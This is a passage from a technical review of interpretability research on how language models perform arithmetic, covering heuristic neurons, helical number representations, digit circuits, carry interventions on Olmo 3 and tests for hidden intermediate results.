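NL is the logit of the correct result divided by the highest logit of any token, and "nothing" means that every component is set to its average activation. The average faithfulness was 0.96, but a circuit can score 0.96 on a problem it gets wrong. If the highest logit is 25, the correct result's is 24.5, and NL(nothing) is 0.5, then NL(circuit) is 0.98 and F is 0.48 / 0.5 = 0.96. The score is therefore not comparable with the faithfulness in *All for One*, which was the share of correct answers.

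An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' fixed output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness in the middle and late layers. Which neurons were important depended partly on the operation, so the researchers studied a separate set of 3,200 for each.

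Many of these neurons have simple activation patterns. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal operands. Some respond to only one operand and appear to supply information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.

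Several such rules can single out a number that none of them identifies alone. Suppose that three neurons each add 1 to the logit of every number that fits their rule:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Tens digit is 5 | Last digit is 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work together in no particular order.

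### Matching neurons to rules

To classify the neurons systematically, they recorded each neuron's activation for every pair of operands from 0 to 300. For rules that promote an answer directly, they multiplied the activation by the amount that the neuron's output vector adds to the correct result's logit. They then ranked the pairs. A neuron matches a rule that covers k pairs if at least 60 per cent of the neuron's top k pairs fit the rule. By this standard, 91 per cent of the neurons matched at least one rule.

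The threshold is harder to meet for some rules than for others. Of the 45,451 subtractions with a result of zero or more, 4,216 have a result between 150 and 180. To match this rule, a neuron must have at least 2,530 of these among its top 4,216, whereas a random ranking would include about 9 per cent, or 390. But the first operand is even in half of all subtractions, so a random ranking would reach 50 per cent on that rule. There are also many rules to try, including 249 remainder rules, 83 for each operand and 83 for the result. Some matches to broad rules may therefore be loose, and an analyst should report the overlap expected by chance beside the observed overlap.

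### Knocking out a rule

A matching pattern doesn't establish that the network uses the neuron in that way, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation tests.

In the first experiment, they set all the neurons for one rule at a time to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not, all of which the model normally solved. For example, 226 − 68 fits the rule about results between 150 and 180, but 226 − 168 does not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on the problems that fit, and by less on the others. The remaining accuracy is consistent with their account, because other rules still favour the correct result and some neurons don't respond to every problem that fits their rule.

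The second test removed neurons from all the rules that fit a given problem. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that did not fit. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and at earlier points in training. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned a different method first and replaced it later.

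The tests are good evidence that the neurons matter for the problems that fit their rules, but they do not rule out an exact calculation earlier in the network. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs an input that already reflects the difference between the operands, at least roughly, because it has to respond to both 226 − 68 and 300 − 142, which share no simple feature of a single operand. The last stage of an exact algorithm must also raise the correct token's logit. It could do so through the same neurons, in which case removing them would reduce accuracy on the same problems.

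The account of errors has a similar limitation. On operands up to 300, Llama 3 8B answered 97 per cent of additions, 96 per cent of subtractions, 92 per cent of divisions and 84 per cent of multiplications correctly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 solved and 50 failed problems. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules cannot explain the failures. The neurons' combined contribution to the correct logit was slightly lower, but it would also be lower in an algorithm that failed because its inputs were noisy. Predicting which wrong answer the model gives would be a stricter test.

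### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and proposed a single procedure for all of them. They found that models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call the whole structure a helix. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, as in this calculation for 25 + 7:

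| Circle | Position of 25 | Position of 7 | Sum of angles | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 10 | 180° | 252° | 432°, or 72° after a full turn | last digit 2 |
| Repeats every 100 | 90° | 25.2° | 115.2° | 32 |

The circle that repeats every 100 is enough in principle, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. They are 36° apart on the circle that repeats every 10, which separates 32 from 33 clearly but puts 32 and 42 in the same place. Using both circles makes the calculation less sensitive to noise.

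Their main intervention was a variation on patching in which they ran GPT-J on a corrupted sum and replaced the activation at the first operand with one calculated from the helix formula for the original operand. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions, and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix also worked for numbers that weren't used to fit it, but it had no causal effect when they assigned the numbers to positions in a random order.

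The helix was less successful on some other tasks. When the model had to multiply a number by 1.5, the helix raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the statistical summary and 7.86 for the real activation. So the representation of numbers may contain something the formula doesn't capture.

In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 mainly read the helices of the two operands, while those in layers 19 to 27 mainly read the helix of their sum. This agrees with evidence from Stolfo and colleagues' result-preserving swaps that layers 14 to 18 carry the operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced the inputs to 4,587 important neurons with fitted periodic functions and set the other neurons to their averages, which gave about 75 per cent of the performance obtained with the real inputs.

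They did not manage to isolate the step that combines the two helices into the helix of the sum. Rotation would require products, as in

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

but a lookup table could also take two positions and return a third. The interventions therefore support the format of the inputs and the output better than they support rotation itself. The evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B than for GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think that Llama probably uses a modified method.

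Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a similar process, in which a model computes separate sums on circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. For 6 + 8, the circle that repeats every 5 gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the circle that repeats every 10 also gives 4. The causal evidence comes from steering, which pushes activations along all the circles at once and makes the circles many times larger than normal. This steering can show that later layers respond to positions on the circles, but not how much those positions contribute when the circles are their usual size.

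### Digits, and parallel routes for size and last digit

Another account is that the model computes each digit of the answer separately. *Modular Arithmetic* looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activations distinguish problems by the digits in one column. For example, a units neuron should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, because both require 7 + 1. The model reads and writes each of these numbers as a single token, so tokenisation does not force it to work digit by digit.

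The test patched only one column's neurons. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source, patching the units neurons should give 573, which combines the first two digits of the base result with the last digit of the source result. In 200 pairs of additions without carries, the model's top answer changed to the predicted mixture in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent.

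Patching the units circuit in the 8B model lowered the probability of the base result by 79 percentage points and raised that of the predicted mixture by 31. Other combinations of base and source digits gained 18 points, and the remaining 30 or so went to answers outside all eight combinations. The patch evidently transferred the last digit in many cases and disrupted the calculation in others. About 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the digit circuits, so the interventions are large. The study also tried several thresholds for including a neuron and reported the best for each circuit, which probably inflates the figures somewhat.

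The third alternative combines an approximate calculation with an exact one. As *Modular Arithmetic* summarises it, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway that estimates the size of the result and another that produces its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first gives roughly 92. The second detects that one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9, and uses a stored rule that such sums end in 5.

The evidence for these routes comes from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's MLPs with more interpretable components trained to imitate them, then graphs how these components affect one another and the output. Because the graph describes the replacement, the researchers also have to intervene in the original model. In one experiment, the model was completing a citation whose year depended on adding numbers that ended in 6 and 9. Replacing the activity for "6 plus 9" with that for "9 plus 9"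 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the stored rule affects the last digit and that the model uses it outside explicit sums, but one example does not show how often the model relies on it.

### How far the accounts disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from describing similar information at different levels.

| Account | Information about the last digit | Information about size |
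|---|---|---|
| Heuristic neurons | remainders and digit patterns | ranges of results |
| Circles | repeats every 2, 5 and 10 | repeats every 100, plus a straight line |
| Digit circuits | units | tens and hundreds |
| Parallel routes | stored sums of two digits | rough estimate |

*Modular Arithmetic* offers some direct evidence for this reading. It reports a neuron in the units circuit that responds to even results and one in the hundreds circuit that responds to results from 900 to 999. Nikankin and colleagues would count both as heuristics. The study examined only the 20 highest-scoring neurons per circuit and layer, and their patterns were judged by eye.

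Rough rules can also combine into a sound algorithm. If one route always gives the correct last digit and another gives an estimate within 4 of the sum, the number closest to the estimate with that last digit is always the correct sum. An estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95, because 85 is further from 92. If the estimate is 89 instead, 6 below the true sum, the closest candidate is 85, and the answer is wrong by 10.

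GPT-J often makes errors of this kind. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether missed carries caused the low answers, but low answers were not significantly more common when the units required a carry. They attribute the errors to how the network reads the answer from the helix. That explanation fits a model with reliable information about the last digit and less reliable information about size, whether it calculates with rotation, stored digit sums or neurons that respond to ranges of numbers.

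The accounts also conflict. Rotation on the circle that repeats every 100 includes any carry automatically, but separate digit circuits need another mechanism to supply it. Rotation should also work the same way for every pair of digits, whereas a stored rule for 6 and 9 could fail while the rule for 7 and 8 still worked. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one part of a wider collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark regard rotation as the central method.

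The studies tested these claims on different behaviours. GPT-J solved 80.5 per cent of sums in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, which used operands below 100 and added an instruction to the prompt. It solved only 23 per cent in Nikankin and colleagues' study, which used operands up to 300 and no instruction. Both teams patched only problems that the model had solved, so they studied different selections of sums. A model may use one method for small numbers and another for large ones.

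### Numerals and number words

A person who can add 44 and 22 can usually add forty-four and twenty-two. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used 2,000 additions and subtractions of two or three numbers. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent for numerals, 36.4 per cent for English words, 17.9 per cent for Spanish and 6.8 per cent for Italian.

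They then asked whether the models solve number words with the same neurons as numerals. For each problem, they reversed the signs, so that 44 + 22 became 44 − 22, and used attribution patching to give each neuron a score estimating how much it made the model favour its answer to the original problem. They defined the numeral circuit as the 1 per cent of neurons with the highest average scores across the numeral problems. They measured each problem's engagement of this circuit by summing those neurons' scores on that problem.

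The measure uses the model's own two answers, even if they are wrong. This makes sense for formats in which the model usually fails, because using the correct answers would mean searching for a circuit that the model may not be using.

On average, the English and numeral circuits had an overlap of 0.145, measured as the number of neurons they shared divided by the number in either. Since the circuits are the same size, this means they shared about a quarter of their neurons, compared with 1 per cent for two random sets. The Spanish and Italian circuits shared about 14 and 13 per cent of their neurons with the numeral circuit. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75, though this is based on only 13 models.

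Engagement also helped to predict which individual problems a model would solve. In English, the correlation between engagement and correctness was significant in 12 of the 13 models, with a median of 0.38. Engagement predicted failure better than success, because answers were almost always wrong when it was low but could still be wrong when it was high.

Attribution patching only estimates effects, so de Varda and colleagues checked the result with exact patching. They ran each model on the sign-reversed problem, replaced the numeral circuit's activations with those from the original problem, and measured how far this restored the preference for the original answer. In 35 of the 38 combinations of model and language they tested, patching restored more of the preference on problems the model solved than on problems it failed, and the difference was significant in 32. The relationship was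 much weaker for random neurons.

This check shows that the circuit affects the model's preference, but not that using the circuit makes the answer correct, because the comparison between solved and unsolved problems is still observational. Short problems could engage the circuit more and also be easier for other reasons. A direct test would increase the circuit's engagement on problems the model fails, for example by inserting activations from the same problem written in numerals, and count how many the model then solves. The test would also need a control that inserts activations from a different problem, to distinguish better calculation from a copied answer.

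Nor is engagement the best available predictor. The entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, predicted correctness about as well or better. In Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues divided the explained variation in correctness among five predictors:

| Format | Share from circuit engagement | Share from output entropy |
|---|---|---|
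| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Circuit engagement still added information in all three languages after controlling for entropy and the other predictors. But if the only goal is to identify which answers to distrust, entropy takes less computation and usually works better. Circuit engagement has the advantage of connecting failures to particular components.

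Locating the components that process numerals and number words does not identify the procedure they carry out, as de Varda and colleagues acknowledge. A set of heuristics could work equally well for both formats, and a model with a sound method of addition could fail on words because it never converts "forty-four" into the form the method needs. Low accuracy on number words is therefore not enough to show that the numeral method is a shortcut.

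### Computing a result without using it to check an answer

A model may also compute a result correctly and then fail to use it in a related task. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short solutions to word problems and asked whether each was valid. Each solution contained a calculation and a final answer, such as "5 + 8 = 13" followed by "Jane has 13 apples".

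One way to check such a solution is to add 5 and 8 and compare the sum with the number in the text. The other is to compare the two written results with each other. Both methods detect an error if one result is 16 and the other is 13, but only the first detects it if both are 16.

All the models could complete the calculation correctly, but they were poor at detecting these consistent errors. Qwen 2.5 1.5B correctly judged both the flawed solution and its correct counterpart in only 12.4 per cent of pairs, because it usually called both valid. When only the calculation contained the error, it judged both correctly in 60.5 per cent of pairs.

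Patching suggested that the models use the second method. Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads in the lower and middle layers that attend strongly between the two written results when their digits match. On solutions with a consistent error, they replaced the activations of six of these heads with those from a solution in which the two results differed, which substantially changed the models' verdicts.

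The correct sum became readable only in layers above those that made the comparison. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore took the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the written result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Qwen's accuracy on consistent errors improved by around 81 per cent, with no marked loss when only the calculation was wrong. So the model could use the information to judge the solution if it arrived early enough. This supports the explanation that the normal timing prevents the model from doing so, although adding a late activation to an early layer creates a state that the model would not otherwise reach. The study covers single-digit additions in models of up to 3.8 billion parameters, and larger models may check their results differently.

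A path established for one output therefore does not carry over to another. A partial sum or result can be present, correct and causally important when the model answers "13" but have little effect when it answers "valid".

### Tests that separate a shortcut from an algorithm

The consistent error was informative because the two methods of checking gave opposite results. The same approach works for calculation. The analyst writes down each proposed rule, finds problems on which the rules predict different answers, and tests the model on them. The sample must include the problems the model gets wrong, because studies that keep only solved problems remove the cases that reveal a shortcut.

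Different procedures also lead to different wrong answers:

| Proposed procedure | Errors to expect |
|---|---|
| Separate memory for each sum | failures on particular pairs, with little relation to neighbouring sums |
| Stored sums of last digits | a wrong last digit whenever a faulty pair of digits occurs |
| Exact last digit with a rough estimate | answers wrong by 10 or a multiple of 10 |
| Rotation with noisy angles | errors spread over all pairs of digits |

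These patterns can overlap, since a noisy rotation may also produce errors of 10. Combining ablation with result-preserving swaps can separate some of the remaining possibilities. Suppose an analyst finds neurons that are active for 36 + 59 and wants to know whether they store the rule for 6 and 9 or respond to any sum that ends in 5. The analyst can ablate them and test the model on 37 + 58, which has the same result and also needs a carry, but whose last digits are 7 and 8.

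| Accuracy after removing the neurons | 36 + 59 and similar sums | 37 + 58 and similar sums |
|---|---|---|
| They store the rule for 6 and 9 | falls | stays the same |
| They respond to results ending in 5 | falls | falls |
| They are not needed | stays the same | stays the same |

The comparison needs many sums of each kind and a control group of neurons with similar average effects on the answer, because randomly chosen neurons are a weak control if most of them have little effect on it. The result in the second row would not show which method the model uses to add, because any method could use those neurons to produce its answer.

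An analyst can also replace the neurons with the proposed rule, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with their periodic functions. For the bag of heuristics, the analyst would give each neuron one fixed activation when a problem fits its rule and another when it does not, and leave its output vector unchanged. The rules are sufficient if the model still solves most problems, but if accuracy collapses, they omit something the neurons contribute.

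Analysts should test the replacement on operands outside the range they used to find the rule. For example, they could fit the rule on sums below 100 and test it on sums from 100 to 199, provided the original model is accurate in both ranges. If the replacement fails on sums the original model gets right, the proposed rule is incomplete. If the replacement and the original model give the same wrong answers to the same sums, that is much stronger evidence for the rule than high accuracy on the sums used to find it.

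## Testing whether a hidden intermediate result is used

Most procedures for calculating by hand produce intermediate results. Adding 36 and 59 column by column produces a carry of 1 on the way to 95, and adding 4, 3 and 2 from left to right produces a partial sum of 7. If a language model follows such a procedure without writing it down, these values should be present in its activations and its answers should depend on them. Studies offer three kinds of evidence for this, which are easy to confuse:

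- The value is decodable, meaning that an analyst can predict it from the activations.
- Changing the activations that supposedly hold the value changes the output.
- Replacing the value with a different one changes the output to exactly the number that arithmetic predicts.

Only an exact change of this kind is good evidence that the model uses the value as a carry or a partial sum.

### Why decoding and disruption are not enough

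The usual decoding tool is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a value from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. Suppose one entry holds the units digit of the first operand and another holds the units digit of the second. The units produce a carry whenever these digits add up to 10 or more, so a probe that adds the two entries and checks whether the total exceeds 9.5 will predict every carry correctly, even if the network never computes the carry.

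Another tool, the logit lens, applies the network's own final decoding step to an activation from an earlier layer. It involves no training, so unlike a probe, it can't learn to do the calculation itself. But later layers may still not use the number it finds.

Disrupting an activation tests whether the network uses it, but not what the network uses it for. If replacing an activation with zeros changes the answer to 36 + 59 from 95 to 85, the activation may have held the carry. A change to 71 would also be an effect, but losing the carry would not produce it.

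### Interchange interventions and learned swaps

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a prediction attached. The analyst first writes down a small causal model of the calculation. For one column of an addition, with digits a and b and an incoming carry c, it could be

- digit written = the last digit of a + b + c
- outgoing carry = 1 if a + b + c is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.

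The analyst then runs the network on a base problem, replacing the activation thought to hold c with the corresponding activation from a source problem. The predicted answer is the small model's answer to the base problem when c is set to its source value. Interchange accuracy is the share of base-source pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer.

A model may encode a carry in a combination of an activation's entries, rather than in the whole activation or in particular entries. Suppose that an activation has two entries, that their sum encodes the carry (0 for no carry, 4 for a carry), and that their difference encodes something else. The base activation is (1, −1) and the source activation is (5, −1). Replacing the base's first entry with the source's gives (5, −1), which transfers the carry but also changes the difference from 2 to 6. Replacing the second entry changes nothing,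 because both activations have the same second entry. Transferring only the carry should give (3, 1), which has the source's sum and the base's difference, but swapping individual entries cannot produce this result.

Distributed alignment search learns which directions to swap:

1. Record the activations of the base and source problems at one layer and token.
2. Rotate both with the same matrix, which describes them along a new set of perpendicular directions.
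3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run.
5. Adjust the matrix to make the predicted answer more probable, and repeat over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

In the example, the search should find the direction in which both entries rise together. A "boundless" version also learns k, the number of coordinates to swap. In 2023, Wu and colleagues used it to look for intermediate values in the language model Alpaca on the task of deciding whether a price fell within a given range.

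When a model is asked whether a price falls within a range, one hypothesis is that it compares the price with each limit separately. Suppose that the base price is 5 dollars, the source price is 9 dollars, and the range is 3 to 8 dollars in both. Replacing the base's upper-limit comparison with the source's should change the answer from "yes" to "no". Replacing the lower-limit comparison should leave it at "yes", because both prices are above 3 dollars. If the swapped activation held only the final answer, the model would answer "no" whichever comparison the analyst meant to swap.

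Merin's clamps also replace an activation along selected directions, but distributed alignment search chooses the directions by how well the swap works, which can lead to overfitting. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, so success on the training pairs is weak evidence, and the analyst has to test the swap on new pairs. Even a swap that passes this test can sometimes work through a route that the network does not normally use.

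### A carry that should change one digit

The following pair tests for a carry into the tens column.

- Base: 3142 + 2523 = 5665. The units are 2 + 3 = 5, so there is no carry.
- Source: 1217 + 4368 = 5585. The units are 7 + 8 = 15, so there is a carry of 1.

The tens digits in the base are 4 and 2, which add up to 6, or 7 with an incoming carry. If the swap transfers the carry, the model should answer 5675. A different answer would suggest that the swap transferred something else.

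| What the swap transfers | Answer to 3142 + 2523 |
|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 5665 |
| The carry into the tens | 5675 |
| The tens digit of the source's answer | 5685 |
| The source's whole answer | 5585 |
| Both units digits, 7 and 8 | 5675 |

The tens digits of the base must not add up to 9. If they did, the incoming carry would produce another carry and change the hundreds digit as well.

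Both answers end in 5, so the swap does not conflict with a units digit the model has already worked out. But transferring both units digits therefore gives the same answer as transferring only the carry. A source such as 1219 + 4369 = 5588 would distinguish the two cases, at least for a swap made before the model settles the units digit. Transferring both digits would then give 5678, while transferring only the carry would still give 5675.

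### The carry experiments on Olmo 3

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, by Niall Dalton, runs this kind of test on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, whose developers have released checkpoints from successive stages of its training. The early checkpoint below was trained on example answers, and the final one was then trained further on preferences and on problems with checkable answers. Both wrote out their working before answering.

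Linear probes predicted carries better than chance at some positions. The table compares their accuracy, averaged over layers and columns, with the accuracy of always guessing the more common carry value.

| Value and position | Always guessing | Early checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming carry, end of the prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Incoming carry, two-thirds through the working | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
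| Incoming carry, at the answer's digits | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |
| Digit of the result, end of the prompt | 25.2% | 22.8% | 22.7% |

At the end of the prompt, the probes closed only about a third of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy, so "decodable" is a generous description. The small training set may explain part of the shortfall, since each probe was trained on at most 192 problems and the activations have 4,096 entries.

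Dalton next tested whether the direction found by the probe controls the answer. At one token and one layer, he moved the activation along this direction to the average position for the opposite carry. As a control, he moved it equally far in three random directions perpendicular to the probe's direction. He measured the log probability of the complete predicted answer minus that of the original answer. Relative to the controls, moving along the carry direction changed this difference by 0.004 in the early checkpoint and −0.002 in the final one. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, and a change of 0.004 raises the odds of the predicted answer relative to the original answer by 0.4 per cent.

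Boundless distributed alignment search can find more complicated arrangements than a single direction. Dalton trained it on 1,024 pairs of four-digit sums, used 256 more to choose the best version, and tested that version on another 64. The pairs followed the rules of the example above. For both checkpoints, the best swap was at layer 7, immediately before the model computed the target column, and replaced just over half of the activation's dimensions.

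| Outcome on the 64 test pairs | Early checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

These percentages correspond to one and eight exact successes. In the early checkpoint, the swap disturbed other digits in more than a third of the pairs but changed the target digit in only one, so it affected the output without controlling the carry. In the final checkpoint, the target digit changed in nine pairs, and in eight of them the complete answer matched the prediction. That may be a weak form of control, but each checkpoint's figures come from a single selected swap, so the difference between the checkpoints could be due to chance in the search.

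Direct patching did no better. After trying 31 layer boundaries and three lengths of text on 16 development problems, Dalton replaced the activations of the eight tokens before the target column at layer 27. On 64 new pairs, the patch never produced the predicted answer. A method with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail on all 64 pairs less than 4 per cent of the time, so the true rate is probably very low. The patch preserved all the other digits 92.2 per cent of the time, which suggests it was too weak rather than too destructive.

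Results differed slightly in a smaller sample of the model's own working. In 15 pairs with clear column boundaries, the same patch raised the log odds of the predicted digit over the original one by 0.29 in the early checkpoint and 0.27 in the final checkpoint, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The effect on the complete answer was much smaller and not distinguishable from zero. Dalton treats these results as exploratory because the controlled test had already failed.

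### Why a swap can fail

The model may have no separate carry to swap. The one-digit lookahead described in *The Lookahead Limitation* would use a variable that sometimes differs from the true carry, and rotation on a circle of 100 numbers needs no carry from the units to the tens. A probe could still predict carries in either case, because they depend on the same digits that these methods use.

Alternatively, the carry may be available in several places. The learned swap changed one location and the patch changed eight tokens, but later layers could still access the operands and most of the written working. If the working contains "2 + 3 = 5, no carry", the model can recover the original carry from the text. The swap would then fail even if the model normally reads the carry from the activation the analyst changed. To test this, the analyst could make the same swap while blocking attention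 to the earlier working and the relevant operand digits. A control that blocks attention without the swap would show how much damage the blocking does by itself.

Dalton also suggests that the carry may be spread over many tokens or layers, or stored in a nonlinear form. Distributed alignment search swaps a linear subspace at one location, so it would miss a value stored along one direction for small digits and another for large ones.

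Finally, the search may have failed. It covered only four of the 32 layers, and 1,024 pairs is few for so many parameters. Running the same search on a network with a known algorithm would show whether it can find a carry when there is one. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) provides suitable candidates. It analyses 44 small transformers trained on addition, subtraction or both, and finds that the addition models converge on a common algorithm, with most more than 99.999 per cent accurate. If the search recovered the carry in such a network but not in Olmo 3, the Olmo 3 result would be stronger evidence about that model than it is now.

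The experiments therefore undermine any claim that the model uses the decoded direction as its carry, but they are much weaker evidence that the model has no carry. The problem extends beyond Olmo 3. According to Dalton, no previous study of a general language model had found a representation that could change a digit, update the resulting carry correctly and leave the rest of the calculation intact.

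### Partial sums in longer expressions

Mamidanna and colleagues' experiments on three-operand sums did not show whether a partial sum forms at the last token, where Llama 3 can do nearly all the calculation.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, found readable intermediate results at that position. They studied expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2), mainly in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They took the activation at the equals sign of this expression and inserted it at the equals sign of 0 + (0 − 0). They counted the intermediate result as present if the model then answered 4, and the final result as present if it answered 7. Later layers could have calculated the 4 from operands in the inserted activation, but the logit lens, which skips those layers, gave consistent results.

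Intermediate results became readable from around layer 31 of 48. In 9 of the 32 types of expression, they then faded as the final result appeared. Li, Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model turns the intermediate result into the final one. But the fading is partly automatic. The model gives only one answer per inserted activation, so the intermediate result disappears from the answers once the final result dominates. In the other 23 types, the intermediate result either rose along with the final result or hardly changed.

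They also replaced the outputs of attention heads with those recorded on a different problem. The expression was (X₁ − X₂) + (X₃ − X₄). Its two differences were readable mainly at layer 33, and its final result was readable from layer 36.

| Heads replaced | X₁ − X₂ readable | X₃ − X₄ readable | Final result readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| Top 16 feeding the layer-33 MLP | 35% | 33% | 27% |
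| Top 32 feeding the layer-33 MLP | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| Top 16 feeding the layer-36 MLP | 50% | 44% | 26% |
| Top 32 feeding the layer-36 MLP | 47% | 42% | 21% |

Replacing the heads that feed layer 33 reduced both the differences and the final result, while replacing those that feed layer 36 reduced only the final result. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that layer 36 relies on the differences from layer 33. But replacing 16 of the layer-33 heads lowered the differences by only 12 and 3 percentage points, while it lowered the final result by 54. The two most important of these heads attend to the operands X₂ and X₄, so the replacement also brought in operand information from another problem. The final result would therefore have fallen even if layer 36 used the operands directly instead of the differences.

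A swap with an exact prediction could distinguish between these explanations. Take (9 − 2) + (8 − 5) = 10 as the base and (6 − 1) + (9 − 1) = 13 as the source. Transferring only the first difference should give 5 + 3 = 8. Transferring only X₁ should give 7, transferring only X₂ should give 11, and copying the final result should give 13.

The same study fine-tuned components with larger estimated causal effects at higher learning rates. The researchers trained on expressions with two or three operations and tested on longer ones.

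| Training method | 4 operations | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 29% | 18% | 15% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model | 77% | 52% | 30% | 22% |
| Fine-tuning selected components | 82% | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| Learning rates based on causal effects | 86% | 64% | 45% | 33% |

The gains suggest that the method found components worth training, but they do not show what information those components carried before training. Training can give a component a new function, and improving a component that only moves operands could be just as useful.

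Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for partial sums in a solved example that precedes the question, as in "1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 6 + 6 + 3 =". In Pythia 12B, they used the logit lens to decode both 1 + 3 and 3 + 4 at the example's equals sign. A model that adds in two steps needs only one of these sums, so finding both suggests that some decodable values are by-products. The operands were no larger than 20, so each partial sum was within 20 of the full sum, and an imprecise representation of the full sum could be mistaken for a partial sum. Comparing the partial sums with other numbers equally far from the full sum would test this.

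The partial sums appeared only in late layers, after most of the information from the example had moved to the question, so Polyakov and colleagues conclude that the model does not use these sums to answer the question. Their other experiments support this more directly. The researchers selected questions that Pythia solved with an example but not without one, then replaced the example's operands with unrelated words, as in "alpha + house + x = 8". The altered example has no partial sums, but the model still solved 69.4 per cent of the questions. Writing the example's result in the wrong format, such as "eight" instead of "8", reduced accuracy to 30.6 per cent.

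The researchers also averaged activations over many examples with different numbers and operations, and added the resulting vector to prompts that had no example. On numerals, accuracy rose from 48.6 to 64.3 per cent, the same as with a real example. The example evidently helps by showing the expected format. These results don't settle whether the model uses 6 + 6 when it answers the question itself.

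### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some models learn to work through a problem in a series of hidden vectors before answering, instead of writing their reasoning as text. In Coconut models, the final hidden vector from one step becomes the input to the next. CODI models also reason in vectors, but they learn partly by matching the internal state of a teacher that writes out its steps. These vectors are convenient mediators because their number and positions are fixed in advance.

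In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained small CODI models with three layers and six hidden steps. In the simplest task, the model receives three numbers, multiplies the first two and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third number and adds 1 again. After each stage, it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 50. For 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate result is 5 (the remainder of 55) and the answer is 21. For 3, 4 and 4, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 3 (the remainder of 53).

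The intermediate result was decodable at all six steps. To test whether the model used it, Liang and Pan swapped hidden vectors between pairs of problems with the same third number. In the example, inserting a vector from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 21 to 3.

| Position of the swap | Answer changed | Changed to the predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the hidden steps | 98.7% | 90.1% |
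| Step 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Step 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% |

At step 3 the swap still affected about half of the answers. By step 5 it produced the predicted answer in only 0.5 per cent of cases, and at step 6 it never did. From decoding alone, all six steps would have seemed equally important. The table also shows that about a fifth of the answers at step 2 changed to something other than the predicted answer, which is why a change alone is weaker evidence than the predicted change.

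Because the third number is the same in each pair, the predicted answer is also the source's answer, so a vector that held only the final answer would pass this test. Liang and Pan ruled this out by changing the third number and then restoring hidden vectors from the original run. If these vectors held the final answer, restoring them should have brought back the original answer, but it had no effect. The third number reaches the answer position directly and combines there with the intermediate result. Copies of the first two numbers could still pass both tests, although this is less likely because the intermediate result is highly decodable.

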